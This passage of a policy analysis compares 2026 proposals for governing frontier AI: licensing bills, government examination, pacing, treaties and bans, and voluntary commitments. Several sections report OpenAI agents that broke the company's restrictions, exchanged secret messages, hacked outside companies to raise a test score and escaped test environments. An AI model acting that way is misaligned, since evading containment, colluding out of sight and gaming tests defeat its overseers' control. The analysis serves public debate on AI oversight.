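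The bill also defines "adequate" safeguards as those good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The test for a medicine is similar, but AI models have no equivalent of clinical trials from which to estimate the benefits or the risk. An optimistic enough estimate of the benefits could justify a lot of risk, so much would depend on the methods that officials approved when they granted licences.

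At least every six months, the verification organisation sends its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the organisation must report this within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

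The fines in this part of the bill are for failures of process, such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. If the organisation concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, that is not itself a violation. Officials could write rules that make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances, but the bill lets them decide which. Without such rules, a developer could leave its safeguards unchanged despite a series of bad reports and the publicity they bring, provided that the danger never became imminent.

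If it did, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable. The company may demand a hearing, but except for constitutional claims it cannot go to court until the final order. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. The bill also bars any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That could be the bill's most attractive clause for developers who dislike unexplained interventions.

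The FRONTIER Act is not law. King reports that it went to two House committees. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill, and wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses.

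Even if the law were enacted promptly, examinations would not start quickly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verification organisation. If officials granted that licence on the day the rules were due, the developers' deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

### Government as the examiner

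ARI sees no healthy market for private organisations, so it would not wait for them to appear. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum standards for five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The framework would also have to state when the developer will stop development or release. If officials and the developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release should halt until they settle the matter.

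ARI wants one team of federal staff to test developers' models and another to inspect their safety practices. The inspection team would be based on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. ARI proposes both because each can find problems the other misses. For example, testers can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold and the company did nothing about it, and inspectors can find that the company never ran a test it had promised.

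Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, one risk area at a time, once officials certify that enough capable ones exist. Government would always carry out some examinations itself, so that it could repeat a verifier's work and notice if standards slipped. It would also always make the judgement of adequacy itself. The FRONTIER Act gives that judgement to private organisations, which is the biggest difference between the two proposals. The bill would also shield licensed organisations from almost all liability if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, whereas ARI would reduce such protection as the public came to depend on their work. Who should choose and pay these organisations is a separate dispute.

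The blueprint treats automated AI research as a special case because it could speed up progress in every other area and leave the standards out of date. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports, much as listed companies report their finances, and would report any material change within four business days. The reports would include figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research and the share of its results that a human reviews.

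Emergency orders would lapse sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. To grant an extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The proposal is still a blueprint with no statutory text, so many of its hardest details remain unwritten.

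### Cost, rigidity and smaller firms

The easiest objection to answer is that outside assessment would cost the largest developers too much. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If a year of assessment cost $20 million, it would add about 0.6% to that spending. Delay could cost more, especially under ARI's rule that development stops during a dispute, and a mistaken examiner could hold up a safe and valuable model.

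The main difficulty for government is staffing. Examiners need skills for which AI companies pay very well, and judging by the AI Office's numbers, a public body can be slow to grow. ARI replies that the examiners it proposes would need dedicated funding and special hiring and pay rules. It expects that government could maintain enough expertise but might eventually have more developers and models than it could examine, in which case private verifiers would handle the excess. King would instead rely on private specialists from the start, with a well-funded CAISI, the US national AI institute, supplying shared testing methods. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the bill that Obernolte introduced contains no such sum.

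A more serious objection is that binding standards are too rigid, and the EU provides the best evidence. Its legislators exempted testing before release, and two years after the AI Act entered into force, the most prominent incidents happened during tests. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by keeping technical criteria out of the statute. Verification organisations propose their own methods and must lose their licences if technology makes those methods obsolete. ARI would have a regulator revise the standards on a regular cycle, provided that the public's margin of safety never falls. That condition would stop companies from weakening their commitments, but it could also make a pointless requirement hard to remove, because someone would have to prove that safety didn't depend on it. Both approaches assume that assessors can measure dangerous abilities well enough to know when a method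 has stopped working.

Critics also worry that fixed compliance costs would burden smaller firms and protect the largest ones. According to Ripon Advance, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, replies that the bill targets only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. AI companies that train nothing near the frontier would have no duties under the bill. The EU presumption protects small firms less, because it depends on compute alone and can apply to a company with little revenue.

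The FRONTIER Act's thresholds may exempt developers that should be covered. King, who supports the bill, points out that a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large, so a laboratory that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would avoid the adequacy assessment. The middle tier has its own revenue test, so the laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework either. King would let either test suffice and would allow officials to lower the compute threshold, which the bill only lets them raise. ARI's blueprint has no revenue test and would cover such a laboratory from the beginning.

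## The view that frontier development must be slowed or capped

Outside examination works best when somebody knows what a safe product looks like. An aviation authority can reject a dangerous wing because engineers know how to build a sound one. People who want to slow or cap frontier development think nobody has that knowledge about AI systems much more capable than today's. If the best available method of control is not good enough, every developer can pass an examination that requires it and the danger remains. A stricter examiner could fail them all, but that would halt development only in the examiner's own country.

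Their main evidence is the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents, which were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Tighter isolation might have prevented all this, so it does not prove that more capable systems cannot be controlled. But a leading developer could not contain the models it already had, and containment would be harder if AI systems took over AI research and produced new generations faster than people could study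 them.

Governments that wait may also lose the option of stopping. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI analyses how they could become unable to restrain advanced AI even if they wanted to.

### Why nobody stops alone

Axios describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves them all worse off when everyone makes it. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. A penalty of 2 for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other did.

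These figures hold only if a lone winner benefits from winning. If developers expected the winner to lose control of its system, they might value winning at 2.5 instead of 4. Each would then pause if it trusted the other to pause too, and verifying that the rival had paused would matter more than punishing it for continuing.

Several companies have promised to stop on their own if they cannot operate safely. The senator's office cites commitments by Anthropic in 2023 and by Meta and OpenAI in 2025, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these. That is a little harsh on OpenAI. Axios reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. Still, a company that pauses alone has strong commercial reasons to keep the pause short.

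Some lawmakers behind the disclosure laws now share this view. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers on three state frontier AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and asked developers to agree on a framework for it immediately. By 14 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

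Proposals for a slowdown differ in what they would limit. Pacing would limit the staff and compute that companies devote to the riskiest research. A negotiated halt would restrict chips, training and research across many countries. The ban now before Congress would outlaw systems with certain abilities.

### Pacing automated AI research

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. The signatories warn that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI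 research.

Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the letter is a request to prepare the means of slowing down, not to slow down now. That probably helped it attract executives whose companies are racing one another. OpenAI similarly said, in a statement the post quotes, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

The letter does not specify what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that the term could cover many policies and proposes a conditional definition. Officials or researchers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute out of that research. The company could redirect these resources to spreading existing AI and developing new applications, or to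 making further automation safer by improving the models or strengthening society's resilience.

Suppose a company uses 30% of its compute for automated AI research when it crosses the threshold. It might move two-thirds of that to drug discovery and to studying how people can supervise its models. It would still use 10% of its compute for automated AI research, and none of its chips would be idle.

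IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster under a pacing limit than it does today. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and in the most worrying scenarios, automated research would produce a jump of that size every week or every day. A limit could rule out progress that fast and still allow far more than companies make now.

The conditional form also makes agreement easier, because it gives a plan to people who expect a company to cross the threshold next year and requires little of people who expect that none ever will. For now, IFP recommends preparations that would be useful whether or not a company crosses the threshold, such as more disclosure about automated research, research on verification, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

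However, IFP leaves open which activities to restrict, whether government should influence where the freed resources go, and how strong the incentives should be. A weak incentive would do little against a rival's lead. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to act if abilities keep growing exponentially.

### A negotiated halt

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would stop the advance towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), mainly by controlling chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared its measures with those of seven other proposals for international agreements.

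| What the draft controls | Measures |
|---|---|
| Existing chips | A registry of chip locations; consolidation of chips in monitored facilities; satellite and aerial searches for undeclared sites |
| New chips | Production tracking and caps; a halt at any factory whose output inspectors cannot track; export controls on chips and chip-making equipment |
| Use of chips | An authority's approval before training; on-site inspectors; reruns of declared work; limits on chips' speed and connections; kill switches |
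| People | Monitoring of researchers' employment; interviews; protection for whistleblowers |

The more chips a cluster has, the sooner a training run on it can reach a given compute limit. Suppose an agreement forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while 100 chips would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the large cluster and largely ignore the small one.

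Better training methods would change this calculation. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, 1,000 chips could produce in 29 days what used to take 10,000 chips the same time. Treaty members would have to lower the limit and monitor many more sites. This is a strong reason for a halt to cover research as well as training. MIRI has studied how much compute researchers used to develop past improvements and what that implies for caps. In June 2026 it published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, on how inspectors might check compliance with an international ban on such research.

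Limits on research would be far more intrusive than limits on chips. A data centre is hard to hide because it fills a building and draws a great deal of power, but an idea for a better training method can fit on a page. To enforce limits on research, a government would have to track what scientists work on and who employs them, which is why the draft includes employment monitoring.

Under the draft, a company that wanted to train a model would first need an authority's approval, and its chips would sit in a monitored facility. Inspectors could later rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they could not establish what certain chips were doing, Article VII would require the operator to switch those chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The operator would have to do this even without evidence of a breach, which most regulation requires inspectors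 to find before an activity must stop.

The draft also puts pressure on countries that do not join. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is the only one of the eight proposals that would restrict those countries' access to cloud computing, and the only one with export controls on chips not designed for AI. They expect that such controls could work today for new chips and monitored facilities, partly because so few firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Finding chips that a state has hidden is harder. Their purely technical analysis leaves aside commercial and sovereignty concerns, which could easily be the larger obstacle, since a state would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable and secret facilities.

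### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

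The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have made a model illegal even if it only matched human performance.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

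- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside the company that built it.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would go through a process similar to the approval of medicines, submitting their plans to the department before development and getting its approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

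Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A developer can count its chips before training begins, but often learns what a model can do only by testing the finished product. A company that trained a model despite a clear risk that it would have a forbidden trait might therefore have broken the law before testing it.

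Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses if this Congress does not pass it.

### What a slowdown would cost

ITIF, a technology think tank, opposes the bill because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, said in a statement, "Banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and speaks enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. IFP takes the lost benefits seriously but argues that pacing would move resources towards useful applications.

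The strength of these replies depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. If advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, a two-year delay would forfeit about 4% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed everything by roughly four percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will still reject the delay, and people whom a new drug would have saved during those two years would gain nothing from it.

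A permanent ban is much harder to justify in this way. It gives up every benefit that only superintelligence could bring, which makes sense if nobody will ever learn to control such systems, but not if researchers need another decade to learn how. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Supporters can correctly answer that a later Congress could repeal the ban once the science improved, but this would put the burden on whoever wanted to restart development.

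### Rivals who do not join

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. On this view, a country that stops development loses its lead to a rival. For the same reason, some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless it comes with an international agreement.

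One answer from advocates of a slowdown is that winning the race is only worthwhile if the winner can control what it builds, since a system that escapes American control is just as dangerous if Americans built it. This argument is persuasive to people who already think loss of control is likely, but less so to a government that worries more about a rival's military than about losing control of its own AI.

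The other answer is to bring rivals into an agreement or hold them back. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, and MIRI's draft is itself a treaty between states. IFP wants American officials to work with China on guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities, while tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. A longer lead would allow more time for a pause, but the controls make cooperation harder, because Chinese officials who see them as an attempt to keep China behind have less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down together.

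Of the three approaches, a ban in one country would be the most vulnerable to this objection. Preparing for pacing is the least vulnerable, because no one has to slow down until a threshold is crossed, and an international arrangement could be ready by then.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

A body that can decide who may train an AI model could use that power to protect favoured companies or keep the most capable systems for the state. MIRI's draft would give inspectors access to data centres and give governments information about where researchers work. The bill would let a cabinet department, whose head answers to the President, decide which advanced systems reach the public. Reuel and colleagues' warning that monitoring hardware could become a tool for spying on individuals is especially relevant here.

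Supporters reply that power will become concentrated anyway if governments do nothing. IFP describes how a company that automated its research might keep models far better than those it sold, and so gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. Sanders similarly objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". This is a fair reason to distrust companies, but it does not establish that a powerful regulator would be trustworthy.

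The design of the enforcer therefore matters as much as the limit. IFP's criteria for near-term policy include avoiding a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. The bill provides for an expert advisory board, but the board could not stop a department from abusing its powers because it can only advise. ARI's expiry date and the FRONTIER Act's time-limited orders would be stronger checks. American courts might be another, and an international authority would need an equivalent. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how model licensing and secrecy rules for research could be challenged under the First Amendment and administrative law.

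### Definitions that catch today's models

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, citing the sponsors' September press release, which described current models as able to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and to automate research in order to build smarter AI. The bill forbids both. Lawyers could argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way. By August, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.

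The trait of deceiving humans is just as broad. A model that bluffs at poker deceives its opponent, but few people would call it a step towards superintelligence. Because the bill also bans possession, a person who merely downloaded a model with one of these traits could be breaking the law.

Supporters might reply that a law meant to stop dangerous development should cover today's most dangerous models. That position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill's reach is limited. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for a more measured approach.

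Limits on chips avoid this problem, but they also restrict harmless large training runs. IFP would set thresholds for specific research activities after careful analysis. This is more precise in principle, but it depends on measurements that hardly anyone outside the companies can make today.

Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. He thinks it might win some Republican support. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the current bill, without a definition, so the drafters would still have to specify how much help from AI makes research a crime.

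## The view that voluntary commitments, existing law and resilience serve better

A poorly drafted ban on deceptive AI could cover a model that bluffs at poker. Better drafting could prevent this, but some people conclude from such mistakes that governments should write few new rules for AI development. They include the Trump administration, free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The administration would rely mainly on cooperation with developers, Cato on existing law, and Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience. Cato distrusts the government's power over AI companies, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor support some compulsory disclosure.

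### Cooperation with developers

Officials who already work with a developer can examine a new model and ask for changes within weeks, much faster than they could write a regulation. The administration also fears that the country would lose its lead over China if rules bound only American companies. Some Democrats agree. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an article on his office's website, that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

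Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This approach also has support abroad. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the international AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first such summit, in 2023, focused heavily on safety.

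The administration has secured cooperation from developers without a new statute. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and then with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to a model. But Anthropic's cooperation was hardly voluntary, because the government had first put export controls on both models, which effectively took them off the market. That gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate.

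### Existing law and narrow fixes

Many arguments about AI are older arguments about speech, privacy or children's safety online, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute (2026). Lawmakers should therefore first ask whether an existing rule covers the harm. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, suggests that existing laws can be used against a frontier developer. It also shows their main limitation, which is that enforcement comes after the harm. The state sued four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

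Cato accepts that some problems, such as cybersecurity and the government's own use of AI, may need specific new rules. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, and to cases where legal uncertainty holds up important work. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, wants existing agencies to oversee AI in their own sectors. It compares a single set of rules for all AI to regulating power generation and electric toasters together.

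Market liberals worry most about the unseen harms of regulation. Cato notes that concerns about Europe's data-protection law kept various AI products from launching there early on, and compares predicting AI's future in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. In testimony to Congress, policy analyst Adam Thierer also pointed to the burden on small firms, quoting a warning that "paperwork favors the powerful". Cato analyst Londono adds that restrictions would keep accumulating if the government tightened the rules every time a more capable model appeared.

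These arguments work better for uses of AI than for frontier development. A medical regulator can judge a tool that reads X-rays, but it has no authority over a developer testing an unreleased model. The toaster comparison also supports separate rules for power stations, and a frontier model is more like a power station than a toaster. The harms to outsiders that Dafoe described are also a market failure in the usual economic sense.

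Cato's scholars would restrain the government as well. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so threatens constitutionally protected expression. Cato also wants Congress to set policy instead of leaving it to executive orders that the next president can cancel.

### AI as a normal technology

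In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to be a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people remained in control. They think the change will be gradual because companies must turn better models into products, workers must learn to use those products, and organisations must rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, because people there demand more evidence of safety.

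If this is right, society will have time to notice harms and adapt to them, and the best defences are often in systems that the developer does not run. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a thief. The recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links, and it works just as well if the thief used a model that no regulator controls.

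Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting who may build advanced AI would make society more fragile. If everyone else depended on models from a few companies, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of services at once, and defenders would have fewer tools. They prefer measures that help no matter how AI develops, including some that supporters of disclosure also want, such as transparency requirements and incident reporting.

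*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) later qualified this argument. The argument's proponents wrote the paper with some of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

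The incidents of 2026 expose a weakness in the argument. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption of AI by hospitals or banks offered no protection. Criminals can also adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can repair its software. Defenders of the normal-technology view could reply that good computer security, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, would have contained the agents. People who want a slowdown doubt that such methods would contain more capable models.

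### Executive Order 14409

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns resilience. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with the government to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It required the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also required the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions, under existing criminal laws, of people who use AI to break into computers.

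The order creates a classified process for testing the hacking ability of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may:

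- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- help choose those partners, who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, the government could start testing on 1 September.

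The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but it does not ban these requirements. Congress could still require licences, and agencies keep the powers existing laws give them.

On 4 August, the White House reviewed a draft of the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to get a particular result. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because outsiders then cannot tell what the government expects of a developer or what happens when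 a model worries the testers.

### The White House accord

The administration added a set of safety promises on 29 September. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document with the President (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, are not among the six. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

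The accord sets out four layers of control but originally had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
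| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Together these layers cover much of what supporters of outside examination want, and they took months rather than years to agree. But no deadline requires the auditor to finish anything, so a company could meet every date in the table before an outsider had examined any model.

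Another Cato post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. City Journal similarly argues that self-regulation offers the best chance of sensible measures, and recalls that Americans in the 1880s feared the railways had outgrown the government. The railways are an awkward precedent for self-regulation, because in 1887 Congress created a federal commission to regulate them.

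### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's latest contribution is even less formal. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential talks over the following months produced ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, published them on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

Under the principles reported in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always control it. The principles also call on developers to address "potential existential risks" and call for AI to expand opportunities for fulfilling work. They include no method for checking a developer's conduct.

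The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors but gives no list of signatories. Citing the BBC, LaCasse describes most of these companies as signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The British government did not issue the principles. It separately plans to negotiate a global agreement on AI for world leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester.

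### How companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on voluntary commitments comes from those AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

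The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| Indicator | Companies, out of 16, with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
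| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to advertise the model. Protecting model weights costs money and wins few customers. Eleven companies provided no evidence that they had met any part of the commitment to protect them, and the average score for that commitment was 17%.

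A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some companies also signed promises that hardly applied to them, because they developed few models of their own. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because the company might have done the same without them.

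Later promises have a similar record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories it names. Zhu found that companies that do publish one often weaken their commitments later.

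In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models got outside test environments, which is evidence that companies sometimes volunteer embarrassing information. The disclosures are less reassuring because California has alleged that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

### Nothing follows from a breach

Critics object that a company can break a voluntary promise without penalty. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing the White House deadlines. In the condition for deterrence, G < p × L, the loss L is limited to damage to the company's reputation and its relations with the government. If a company gains 10 by breaking a promise and loses 15 if caught, the chance of detection p must exceed two-thirds to deter the breach. That is hard to achieve when the company controls most of the evidence,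 and the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

One answer is that voluntary promises can turn into law. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the original commitments, says companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Safety frameworks have already gone from a promise in Seoul to a legal duty in California, and the frameworks companies had published gave lawmakers examples to work from.

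The accord could develop in the same way. It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering doing so. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who worries about its dangers, also saw value in voluntary measures as a first step. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that companies can start regulating themselves quickly, but will have an incentive to cut corners unless the same compulsory rules apply to everyone.

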